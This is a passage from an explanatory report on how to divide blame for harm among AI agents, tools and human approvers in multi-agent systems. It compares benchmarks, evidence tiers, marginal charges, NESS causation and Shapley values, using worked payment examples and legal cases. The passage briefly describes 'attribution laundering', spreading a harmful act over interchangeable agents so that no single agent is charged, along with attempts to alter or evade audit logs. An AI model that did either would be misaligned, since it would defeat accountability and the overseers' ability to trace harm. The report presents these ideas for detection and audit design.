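| Shortlist first (Sun and colleagues) | 63.0 | 27.8 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| Tracing errors (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |

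The best methods now usually name the right agent, but on long logs they still miss the right step more often than they find it. The differences among the top rows mean little because Zheng and colleagues' percentages correspond to only 28 long logs. Opus 4.8 found the right step in only one more log than Opus 5, and the 95 per cent interval around Opus 4.8's score runs from about 24 to 58 per cent.

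Models may also contain more information than their answers reveal. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48 per cent of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in 14 per cent at best. This method requires access to these activations, which closed models do not offer.

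#### Why one decisive step is not enough

Even a perfect score on Who&When would not be enough to divide responsibility for harm. In the payment example, the benchmark's definition would probably pick out the agent's missed check, since a careful agent would have stopped the payment. That would leave out the tool and the approver, although the Shapley value assigns them half the harm between them. If there are two redundant faults, such as the same stale record in two lookup tools, no single correction makes the task succeed, so there is no decisive step.

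Experts also often disagree about which step is responsible for a failure. Three experts independently marked 289 logs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and they differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, two analysts judged the agents against different reference behaviour, since one expected them to search the web first and the other accepted starting with code. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

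In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoided the disagreement by creating the faults themselves. They replayed successful runs up to a chosen point and then inserted an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But each run has only one inserted error, so the benchmark cannot show whether a method handles faults that cause harm only in combination.

#### Estimating shares without re-runs

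Jiang and colleagues calculate shares for all the agents from a single log. A language model traces each scored point in the final answer back to the agents whose content supports it. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents that could have supported the point and uses the Shapley value to divide credit for it. If one agent supplies a fact, a second writes the answer from it, and a third rephrases the fact in a message that goes unused, the first two each get half the credit and the third gets none.

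On 50 medical questions with three agents, an exact Shapley calculation took an average of 96 model calls per question, while Jiang and colleagues' method took 14. The rank correlation between the two sets of shares was 0.81, where 1 means the same ranking. Leave-one-out took 55 calls, and its rank correlation with the exact shares was only 0.58.

Jiang and colleagues designed this test so that the agents worked on separate parts of a question and their contributions simply added up. The test left out interactions between faults, the main source of harm in layered systems. When the researchers examined the worst errors, they found that the method sometimes missed alternative routes to the same result and penalised agents unequally when several had jointly failed a requirement. An investigator could use a method like this to choose which re-runs to do, but should not base payments on it alone.

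### How much a finding may claim

Sardianos and colleagues propose four tiers of evidence, each of which limits what an investigator may claim:

| Tier | Evidence | What the investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from the log | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed log from one recorder, with proof that it is unaltered and complete | What the log records, and advice on repairs |
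| E2 | E1 plus re-runs, with intervals and the extent of the search | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2 plus agreement from independent recorders in separate organisations | Which principal was involved |

At tier E2, a party counts as a cause only if the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for its effect is above a threshold the investigator declares with the finding. Failing to find a cause does not clear anyone. The published accounts of the PocketOS deletion would probably reach only E0, because no sealed log is public. In the payment example, the paying company could use its own logs and re-runs to show that outdated bank details contributed to the loss. To hold the tool's vendor responsible, it would also need matching records from outside the company.

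The highest tier an investigation can reach depends on what the companies set up before the accident. Without sealed recording, it cannot get past E0. Reaching E3 also requires a standing arrangement in which each organisation regularly publishes a digital fingerprint of its log and discloses the contents only under legal process. The fingerprints are small enough to keep for years, but the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs themselves for only six months, which may be too short for a lawsuit. Sardianos and colleagues also designed the recording to expose attempts to alter or evade it.

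HANSARD is an untested design. It leaves open whether companies could afford this much recording in everyday use, and it identifies the question of when a re-run is valid as the largest gap. The tiers are still useful because they prevent anyone from having to pay for harm based only on a plausible account of a log.

### When a party's conduct is uncertain

Even a complete log can leave a party's conduct unclear. It may record that the approver clicked "approve" but not whether they looked at the invoice. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a method Blackstone-consistent if it never assigns a party more blame than it would with full knowledge of everyone's conduct. The name refers to the English jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

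To apply the principle, the investigator considers every pattern of conduct that fits the evidence, calculates each party's share under each pattern, and assigns each party its lowest share. Suppose the evidence shows that the approver skipped scrutiny on somewhere between 60 and 100 per cent of payments, and the true figure is 100. The Shapley shares are then:

| Approver's carelessness | Agent | Tool | Approver | Unassigned |
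|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 100 per cent | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Best guess of 80 per cent | 52.5 | 19.5 | 30 | 18 |
| Blackstone-consistent, 60 to 100 per cent | 45 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 36 |

The protection leaves 36 of the 120 unassigned. It also reduces the shares of the agent and the tool, because their faults do less harm when the approver is careful more often. Using the best guess leaves only 18 unassigned, but if the approver had skipped scrutiny on 60 per cent of payments, a share of 30 would be 7.5 too high.

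Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with two and four agents. Shapley shares based on a best guess typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone-consistent version never assigned an agent too much, but its total blame shrank as the uncertainty grew. The marginal rule fared worst, because even modest uncertainty reduced the total blame under its consistent version to zero. That version takes the team's lowest plausible performance with an agent improved and subtracts the highest plausible performance without the improvement.

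Errors in the re-runs also leave some harm unassigned if the investigator treats them with the same caution. With the interval from the 100 test payments, the lowest plausible shares are 57.0 for the agent, 21.8 for the tool and 32.8 for the approver, which leaves 8.4 of the total harm of 120 unassigned. The total is the same whatever the true rate at which careful approvers miss bad payments, but the lowest shares rely on conflicting assumptions about that rate. The agent and the tool get their lowest shares if careful approvers miss few bad payments, while the approver gets the lowest share if they miss many.

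Assigning too little blame leaves more of the loss with the victim. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that it may also mean agents face no penalty for bad behaviour. Companies that need the shares of blame to add up to the whole could agree in advance to interpret a missing record against whichever party had the duty to keep it. That party would lose the protection of Blackstone consistency but would have a reason to keep good records.

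## Charging each party the harm it alone could have prevented

The marginal rule is the easiest of the three rules to apply to a harm table. It charges party *i* the amount v(N) − v(N without *i*), where N is the set of all parties at fault. In the payment example, v(N) is 120:

| Party | Harm if this party alone had behaved as it should | Marginal charge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0 | 120 |
| Tool | 60 | 60 |
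| Approver | 30 | 90 |
| Total | | 270 |

Each charge is correct on its own. A careful approver, for example, would have cut the expected harm by 90. But the charges add up to 270 for a harm of 120, so whoever collected them would receive 150 more than the harm.

When faults are redundant, the rule collects too little. Suppose two interchangeable agents both clear a bad invoice, and either clearance is enough to cause the full expected harm of 120. If the first agent had been careful, the second would still have caused an expected harm of 120, so the first agent's charge is 120 − 120 = 0. The second agent's charge is zero for the same reason. The victim gets nothing, although both agents were at fault and no other party was.

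### Why the charges miss the total

With two parties, the rule's error equals the extra harm that comes from combining the faults. Let I be this extra harm, so that v(both) = v(1) + v(2) + I. The first party's charge is v(both) − v(2), which equals v(1) + I, and the second party's is v(2) + I. The charges add up to v(both) + I because the rule counts I twice. The rule therefore charges too much for complementary faults, where I is positive, and too little for redundant faults, where I is negative. For the interchangeable agents, I is 120 − 240 = −120, so the charges add up to zero.

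The charges also add up to more than the harm when there are three parties. The harm of 120 in the payment example consists of 15 from the agent's fault alone, 15 from its combination with the tool's fault, 45 from its combination with the approver's, and 45 from all three together. Correcting any one of the faults behind a piece of harm removes that piece, so the marginal rule charges it in full to every party involved. The charges therefore total 15 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 45 × 2 + 45 × 3 = 270.

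If a system has both kinds of fault, the errors can cancel and leave a correct total that is badly divided. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes three firms that pour chemicals into a salmon pond. The fish die if the total exceeds 75 units. The first firm pours in 50 and the other two 30 each. Without the first firm, the total would have been 60, so its marginal charge is the whole loss. If only one of the other two had poured in nothing, the total would still have been 80, so they each pay nothing. The charges add up to exactly the loss, but Ferey and Dehez consider this division hardly fair, because the first firm's chemicals alone would have killed no fish.

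A payment agent that skips its check and consults two lookup tools holding the same stale record is in the same position as the first firm. If the payment goes wrong only when the agent is careless and at least one tool is out of date, the agent's principal pays for all of the harm and the tools' vendors pay nothing.

### Scaling the charges to fit the bill

One remedy is to multiply every charge by the same factor so that the charges add up to the total harm. In the payment example the factor is 120/270, and the charges become 53.3 for the agent, 26.7 for the tool and 40 for the approver. These are fairly close to the Shapley shares of 60, 22.5 and 37.5, and calculating them takes fewer rows of the harm table. But a scaled charge no longer equals the harm that the party could have prevented, which weakens its incentive to take care.

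Scaling cannot help the victim of the two interchangeable agents, because both charges are zero and multiplying them by any factor still gives zero. It also works badly when faults are almost redundant. Suppose the second agent's fault alone would have caused a harm of 119 instead of 120. The first agent's marginal charge is then 1 and the second's is still 0, so scaling makes the first agent pay the entire 120. Re-runs are rarely precise enough to detect a difference of less than one per cent between two agents, so in practice sampling error could determine which one pays.

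### An index of how faults interact

Sardianos and colleagues measure the mismatch between the charges and the harm with what they call the synergy residual. This is the harm averted by removing everyone, minus the sum of the harms averted by removing each party alone, all divided by the harm averted by removing everyone. The formula works equally well if "removing" a party means that it follows its reference behaviour. In the payment example, the residual is (120 − 270)/120 = −1.25. For the two interchangeable agents, it is (120 − 0)/120 = 1, the highest possible value.

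The index is meant to detect what Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering, which is spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Under the marginal rule, someone who did this would escape all charges. The index would rise towards 1, showing that the harm came from the combination. It would not show intent, because, as Sardianos and colleagues warn, engineers produce the same pattern when they duplicate agents to keep a system running if one fails.

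Values below 1 are harder to interpret. If the harm requires all *n* faults, the index is 1 − *n*, so it is −1 for two faults and −9 for ten. If the agent is careless and both its lookup tools are stale, the index is 0, the same value as when faults do not interact. Sardianos and colleagues say they have not calibrated the index or studied partly redundant systems. The index is still an easy check for anyone who uses the marginal rule, since it needs only one more row of the harm table, the one with nobody at fault.

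### Two fires and the NESS test

Lawyers faced the problem of redundant faults long before AI agents existed. Ferey and Dehez discuss an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American accident law. Two campers each fail to put out a campfire, and the fires join and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither camper is a but-for cause of the loss, because the lodge would have burned without that camper's fire. In Ferey and Dehez's terms, a but-for cause is a party whose marginal charge equals the whole loss, and here both charges are zero. Under the Restatement, each camper's negligence is nevertheless a cause. The same is true under the Principles of European Tort Law for activities that would each have caused the damage at the same time.

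In another of the Restatement's cases, three people lean on a car parked at a mountain lookout, and it rolls over the edge. Any two of them could have moved it, but one alone could not, so no single person's fault was either necessary or sufficient for the harm.

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test identifies the causes in both cases. A fault is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without it. The first and second people's pushes were together enough to move the car, and neither would have been enough without the other, so both are causes. The same reasoning applies to the third person. Each of the two interchangeable agents' faults was sufficient by itself, so each is a cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the test, and Richard Wright worked it out in detail, according to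 *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014).

*AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing harm in multi-agent systems, connects the test to re-runs. It considers systems in which an extra fault never prevents harm. In these systems, a party is a NESS cause exactly when its fault belongs to some set of faults that would have to be corrected together, with none left out, to prevent the harm. So an investigator who finds that no single correction prevents the harm can try pairs, then threes. With the interchangeable agents, only correcting both prevents the harm, so both are causes.

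The NESS test assumes that harm either happens or does not. When harm varies in size, the list of causes depends on the amount in question. In the payment example, the agent's fault alone brings the expected harm to 15, so only the agent is a cause of the harm reaching 15. Reaching 30 takes the agent's fault plus either the tool's or the approver's, so all three are causes. At 60, the tool is no longer a cause, because the agent's and approver's faults are enough without it, while the agent's and tool's faults are not. Reaching 120 takes all three faults, so the tool is a cause again.

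Even for a single yes-or-no harm, the test does not measure how much each cause contributed. Ferey and Dehez describe a bridge that collapses under 16 or more units of weight. Three people have left weights of 6, 3 and 3 units on it when a 10-unit train arrives, and it collapses. With the train, the heaviest weight would have been enough by itself, while the two lighter ones would have been enough only together. All three are NESS causes, and Ferey and Dehez use the Shapley value to determine whether the heaviest contributed more.

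### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade causes by how close each one came to being decisive. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on that party. A but-for cause has *k* = 0, so its degree is 1, and a party that is not a cause has a degree of 0. With the two interchangeable agents, the harm would depend on either one if the other were careful, so *k* is 1 and each agent's degree is 1/2. If the agents' principals paid in proportion, each would pay 60 of the 120.

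The degrees add up to 1 in this case only by coincidence. In Chockler and Halpern's main example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6, and the total is 11/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1, and the total is 6. The table compares the marginal rule with the degree of responsibility, giving each charge as a fraction of the loss:

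| Case | Marginal charges | Degrees of responsibility | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interchangeable agents | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Car, any two of three pushes enough | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Bridge, weights of 6, 3 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Pond, 50, 30 and 30 units | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| Two faults, both necessary | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

The degree of responsibility is never zero for a NESS cause in these cases, so it fixes the marginal rule's worst failure. It doesn't fix overcharging, as the last row shows, and it is the same for the heavy weight on the bridge as for the light ones. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree is designed for comparing one case with another, whereas dividing responsibility requires comparing the parties within a case. The degree depends only on the smallest group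 of changes that includes a party, not on how many such groups there are.

A party can lower its degree of responsibility by being ready to make more mistakes. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, imagine an assassin who poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it later if it had still been clean. Saving the victim would require changing both actions. Only the first counts as a cause, so the standard formula gives the assassin a degree of 1/2, although nobody else did anything wrong. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not count further changes to a party's own actions, which raises the assassin's degree to 1.

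Chockler and Halpern's method has one advantage over every rule that works from a harm table alone, which is that it can distinguish cases with the same table. Suppose one agent pays the wrong account at nine. A backup agent with the same stale record would have paid that account at ten, but finds the invoice already settled. The harm table shows 120 for either fault alone and 120 for both, just as it would if the agents had acted together. Any rule that uses only the table and treats identical entries alike must therefore charge the two agents the same amount, although only the first made the payment.

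Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem using an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. In a model that records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1, or 1/2 if the analyst refuses to consider a world in which Billy throws and misses. For the two payment agents, the equivalent information is in the log, which shows which one sent the money.

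How well the degree matches ordinary judgement is unclear. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, cites evidence that it captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* calls the definition "admittedly" naive and suggests 1/2ᵏ as one alternative, which would still give the two interchangeable agents 1/2 each but would give three such agents 1/4 each instead of 1/3.

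### Finding what to repair

The overlap between marginal charges is not a problem for a developer choosing a repair, as long as the developer recalculates the charges after each one. If the company in the payment example makes the agent careful first, repairing the tool or the approver's routine prevents no further harm. If it repairs the approver's routine first, the expected harm falls to 30, and updating the tool then prevents a further 15 instead of the 60 it would have prevented alone.

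The best repair also depends on what each repair costs, and that cost doesn't affect how much harm a party's fault did. Suppose that retraining the agent costs 100, better scrutiny by the approver costs 50, and updating the tool costs 5. On its own, each repair would bring a net gain of 20 for the agent, 40 for the approver and 55 for the tool. After the tool's update, the remaining harm is 60, and neither of the other repairs would save more than it costs. The company should therefore repair only the tool, even though the tool has the smallest marginal charge.

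Lu and colleagues found that the marginal rule, or leave-one-out, identifies bottleneck agents about as well as methods that need more computation. Across their four benchmarks, its rankings correlated with the Shapley rankings at an average of 0.82 when the researchers removed agents and about 0.63 when they replaced models. When they changed the highest-ranked agents one after another, leave-one-out trailed the Shapley value by only 0.004 on a test where a typical score was 0.38.

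Leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. The largest saving came from replacing models on the office-task benchmark, WorkBench, where the cost in dollars was only 5.3 times lower. When the researchers removed agents, leave-one-out used 2.2 to 3.3 times fewer tokens. This saving is smaller than the reduction in configurations tested, from 63 to seven for a team of six, probably because leave-one-out tests nearly complete teams, which use the most tokens.

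Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings agreed most closely when a team had one essential agent, such as the orchestrator or the only agent that could write code. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in place and ranked the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average. On WorkBench, two agents had the same role, handling customer records and email, and the second added nothing to the full team. Leave-one-out gave most WorkBench agents a score near zero. In the two layouts without an orchestrator, the correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings was only 0.50 and 0.10.

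A developer who relied on leave-one-out could therefore miss a pair of redundant faults that need repairing together. The degree of responsibility helps because its inverse is the size of the smallest set of repairs in which a given repair makes the difference. A fault with a degree of 1 can be fixed alone, while one with a degree of 1/2 needs a second repair as well. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) uses the degree to explain failures in software-controlled machines. Exact calculation is intractable for such systems, so the method estimates the degree by sampling.

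When a developer uses scores to decide which agent to repair, the scored change (improving an agent's prompt or removing the agent) can matter more than the choice between leave-one-out and the Shapley value. Lu and colleagues improved the prompt of one agent per team and compared three ways of choosing that agent. Teams succeeded on 48.0 per cent of tasks when the researchers used leave-one-out scores for improved prompts, 49.1 per cent when they used Shapley values for improved prompts, and 44.2 per cent when they used Shapley values for removing agents.

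## Dividing the harm by the Shapley value

The marginal charges in the payment example come to 270 for a harm of 120. The Shapley value avoids this mismatch by introducing the faults one at a time. The calculation starts with everyone careful, switches the parties to their actual conduct one after another, and charges each party the increase in expected harm when it switches. The increases take the harm from 0 to 120, so they add up to exactly 120 in any order. A party's share is its average increase over all possible orders:

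| Order of the faults | Agent adds | Tool adds | Approver adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, tool, approver | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| Agent, approver, tool | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| Tool, agent, approver | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Tool, approver, agent | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Approver, agent, tool | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Approver, tool, agent | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 22.5 | 37.5 |

The orders serve only to compute an average and need not match the order of events. The agent's fault adds only 15 when it comes first, because a careful approver still catches three in four bad payments, and adds the whole 120 when it comes last.

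In general, the share of party *i* among *n* parties is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parties, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before party *i*. With three parties, it is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if S contains one of them. The agent's share is therefore 15/3 + 30/6 + 60/6 + 120/3 = 60.

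In 1959, John Harsanyi offered a simpler way to read the result. He gave each set of parties a "dividend", the harm that the set causes beyond the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the set, as Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) explain. In the payment example, the dividend is 15 for the agent alone, 15 for the agent and tool together, 45 for the agent and approver together, and 45 for all three. The approver's share is half of the 45 for the agent and approver plus a third of the 45 for all three, which makes 37.5.

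The Shapley value assigns 60 to each of the two interchangeable agents that both clear a bad invoice, while the marginal rule assigns them nothing. Whichever agent comes first in the order adds 120 and the other adds nothing, and each comes first in half the orders. The dividends give the same result. Each agent alone has a dividend of 120 and the pair has a dividend of −120, which the two split equally, so each agent's share is 120 − 60 = 60.

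### Harm added and harm averted

An investigator could also start with every party at fault and correct the faults one at a time. Correcting the agent's fault, then the tool's, then the approver's averts harm of 120, 0 and 0, respectively. These figures match the last row of the table, where the faults occur in the reverse order. Every order of correction has a matching reverse order of faults, so each party's average is the same whether the investigator counts harm added or harm averted.

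Without the averaging, the result depends heavily on the starting point. Shah considers two steps that make a run fail only if both go wrong. If the investigator tests each step while the other stays wrong, each seems fully responsible, and the effects add up to about twice the failure. If the other step is decided again as well, each seems irrelevant, and the effects add up to about zero. The Shapley value gives each step half of the responsibility.

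Shah also makes sampling more efficient by pairing each randomly chosen order with its reverse. In the payment example, the agent adds between 15 and 120 in a single order, but its average over a pair is always between 45 and 67.5.

However, the Shapley value does not distinguish a fault that was enough to cause the harm from one that was necessary for it. Two faults get half each whether either would have been enough alone or both were necessary. In the bridge case, the heavy weight was enough without the two light ones, while in the pond case the first firm's chemicals were necessary but not enough. Yet the heavy weight and the first firm both get 2/3, and the others in each case get 1/6 each. The Shapley value does give the heavy weight a larger share than the light ones, whereas the degree of responsibility is the same for all three. But anyone who thinks it worse to cause a disaster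 single-handedly than to be one necessary part of it will need more information than the shares provide.

### Whether the axioms suit blame

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: full allocation, symmetry, the null-party condition and additivity. The appeal of these axioms depends on whether the shares represent payments or blame.

Full allocation means that the shares add up to the harm. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) notes that the law requires this, punitive damages aside, because the victim should recover the whole loss and no more. Blame may not work this way. *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues that it is a mistake to think of each outcome as having a fixed amount of responsibility to share out. On this view, how responsible someone is depends on that person,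 the outcome and the relationship between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. Shapley shares are therefore a sensible way to divide compensation but a poor measure of how badly an agent behaved. If ten interchangeable agents had cleared the bad invoice instead of two, each agent's share would be 12 instead of 60, although each behaved just as carelessly.

Symmetry requires equal shares for two parties whose faults add the same harm to every set of other faults. The economist Peyton Young, whom Ferey and Dehez quote, warned that this is implausible if the parties differ in another way that matters. Suppose two vendors' tools return the same stale record, but one vendor had ignored complaints about it for months. The two faults add the same harm in the harm table, so the vendors get equal shares, but few people would blame them equally.

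A null party, one whose fault never changes the harm, must receive a share of zero. This matches the legal principle that nobody should pay for a loss to which their wrong did not contribute. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* departs from this principle in an experiment on diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. A weak image classifier made the diagnoses and was supposed to pass uncertain cases to a stronger classifier, which stood in for a doctor. In 83 cases, the weak classifier kept and misdiagnosed a case that the stronger one would also have got wrong. The paper still holds the AI and the designer of the referral mechanism responsible, on the grounds that an AI should ask for help when help might prevent an error.

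Dividing expected harm removes much of this conflict. The stronger classifier would have avoided the error in another 73 cases, so the failure to refer cases raised the expected number of errors. A party with that fault is therefore not a null party, even though its fault made no difference in the 83 cases.

Additivity means that if a harm consists of two separate harms, each party's share of the total equals its shares of the two added together. A court can then divide lost money and lost working time separately or together and reach the same result. Additivity is doubtful as a claim about blame, since a careless act with two bad consequences is not obviously twice as blameworthy as the same act with one.

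The analyst must also use the same reference behaviour for both harms. Mu and Najib instead compare each party's behaviour with whatever conduct would best prevent the outcome in question. Under their method, responsibility for "one outcome or the other" is not always the sum of the separate responsibilities, although they state that it is when the outcomes cannot occur together and are avoidable. Suppose a careless agent pays whichever account a tool names, and the tool names wrong account X when it could have named wrong account Y. Either party could have prevented the payment to X, so each gets 1/2 for that outcome. Neither gets anything for a payment to Y, which did not happen. But only the agent could have prevented a payment to X or Y, so its responsibility for that outcome is 1, twice the sum of its separate shares. The error in the proof is a reversed inequality about minimums. With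 one fixed reference behaviour for the tool, the shares would add up.

#### Young's alternative

In 1985 Young showed that full allocation, symmetry and strong monotonicity are enough to single out the Shapley value, without additivity or the null-party condition. Strong monotonicity means that if a party's fault adds at least as much harm to every set of other faults in one case as in another, its share is at least as large in the first case. A party's share therefore depends only on the harm its own fault adds to each set of other faults.

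Marginal charges scaled to add up to the total harm fail this test. Suppose the agent's fault in the payment example caused an extra 30 of harm regardless of what the others did. The tool's and the approver's faults would add as much harm as before, so their Shapley shares would stay at 22.5 and 37.5, and the agent's would rise to 90. The scaled marginal rule would raise the tool's charge from 26.7 to 30 and the approver's from 40 to 45, charging them for part of the agent's extra harm.

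This is probably the best argument for using the Shapley value to divide payments, because a company can check its share without disputing harm that its own fault did not affect. It is a weaker argument for using the value to divide blame, because under strong monotonicity, as under symmetry, a party's share cannot depend on how serious its misconduct was.

### Ability to prevent the harm

In Mu and Najib's snowy junction, the dividends are 0.48 for the first car alone, 0.08 for the second alone and 0.32 for the pair, which again gives shares of 0.64 and 0.24. If the second car had brakes that never failed, even on snow, its share would rise to 0.6 and the first car's would fall to 0.4. A party with better means of preventing harm therefore bears more responsibility when it does not use them. This matches ordinary judgement but could discourage owners from fitting better brakes.

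*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, by Friedenberg and Halpern, also considers the cost of prevention and whether the parties could have coordinated. In its main example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects many others to overfish, so each can say that restraint would have changed nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern measure the group's blame by how much the group could have reduced the probability of the bad outcome by coordinating. They multiply that reduction by (N − extra cost)/N, where N sets how much weight cost receives. If the fishermen had no common language, coordinating would have been very costly, so the group's blame is close to zero.

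The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members, based on the blame of every smaller group within it. Friedenberg and Halpern calculate this for a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. One of the five believed that each of the others had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that the members could raise this chance by putting pressure on one another, at a cost of 100 each, and that switching her own vote would cost her 2,000.

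Given her beliefs, pressure from all seven would have raised the chance of passing the bill by 0.453. After accounting for the cost, the group's blame is 0.390, and her share is 0.073. If switching her vote had cost only 500, her share would have been 0.120 and the group's blame would have stayed the same. If she had expected pressure to be less effective, the group's blame would have fallen to 0.317, but her share would have risen to 0.079 because her own vote would have mattered more.

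The other six members share the remaining 0.317 equally, about 0.053 each. These include the two who voted yes, because they could also have pressured their colleagues. The method therefore assigns blame for missed chances to organise as well as for bad votes. The result also depends on whose beliefs the analyst uses, a choice Friedenberg and Halpern leave open. For software agents, a designer usually decides which agents can communicate, so much of the blame for failing to organise may belong to a party outside the group.

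### Harms that follow in sequence

Harm often grows in steps, with each fault making the next one possible. Ferey and Dehez call such cases sequential liability games and take an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts. One driver parks dangerously, a second crashes into the parked car, and a third hits the second driver, who is standing in the road to inspect the damage. The harm table for such a game needs only one figure for each party, the immediate damage it causes, because the sequence stops at the first party that behaves properly.

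Suppose a payment agent pays a fake invoice and loses 60. A second agent takes that payment as proof that the supplier is genuine and pays another invoice, losing 30. A scheduling tool then sets up a standing order, which loses another 30. Each party shares the damage at its own step and at every later one:

| Damage | First agent | Second agent | Scheduling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First invoice, 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
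| Second invoice, 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Standing order, 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 25 | 10 |

The scheduling tool's share does not depend on how much was lost before it acted. Ferey and Dehez call this property upstream independence. They prove that in sequential cases the Shapley value is the only rule that has this property, allocates all of the harm, and satisfies a form of symmetry in which a party that does no immediate damage pays the same as the next party in line. Equal division, for example, lacks upstream independence, since it would charge the scheduling tool 40, mostly for losses that came earlier.

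Ferey and Dehez also call a division "unobjectionable" if every group of parties pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage that its faults added. The Shapley shares pass this test in all sequential cases, and also in the payment example. No division can pass for the two interchangeable agents, because each would have to pay at least the full bill of 120 and at most zero, since its fault added no damage. The Shapley value still gives an answer there, but either agent's principal could object to it.

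### Weights for misconduct

Courts often want a more negligent party to pay more than an equal share. The weighted Shapley value allows this by splitting each dividend in proportion to weights instead of equally. Ferey and Dehez show that this matches the Restatement's two-step method. The court first divides the damage by causation into parts, each with its own set of responsible parties, and then assigns percentages of responsibility within each part.

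Their main illustration is an English case from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weakened by polio, fell on the badly maintained forecourt of the bank where she worked. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008. The bank alone was responsible for the first amount, and the court held the bank 25 per cent and the hospital 75 per cent responsible for the second.

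| Method | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Court's division (weights of 25 and 75 per cent) | £81,947 | £84,006 |
| Equal weights (ordinary Shapley value) | £109,949 | £56,004 |
| 25 and 75 per cent of the whole damage | £41,488 | £124,465 |

The last row shows the result of skipping the first step and applying the court's percentages to the whole damage. The bank would have paid less than the damage from the fall alone, and the hospital would have paid for part of an accident that happened before it saw the patient.

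The case is only weak evidence that courts reason in terms of Shapley values, because any split of the £112,008 between the two parties would have matched some pair of weights. More usefully, the formula extends the court's method to tables with many overlapping parts. If a court judged the approver's fault in the payment example to be twice as serious as the agent's or the tool's, the shares would be 48.75 for the agent, 18.75 for the tool and 52.5 for the approver.

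When faults are redundant, weighting can make the worse agent pay less. Suppose a court gives one of the two interchangeable agents a weight of 3/4 because its misconduct was worse, and the other a weight of 1/4. Their joint dividend is −120, a discount that is split by weight, so the worse agent pays 120 − 90 = 30 and the better agent pays 120 − 30 = 90. Counting harm averted instead of harm added leaves only one dividend, 120 for correcting both agents, and the worse agent pays 90 of it. But when both faults are necessary, the same change makes the worse agent pay less. The weighted value usually depends on which way the harm is counted, unlike the ordinary Shapley value.

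Economists have known since Guillermo Owen's work in 1968 that a player's weight does not measure its bargaining power (Haeringer, *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, 1998). A contract that uses weights for misconduct should therefore include worked examples with redundant faults and state which way the parties will count the harm.

### An application to simulated societies

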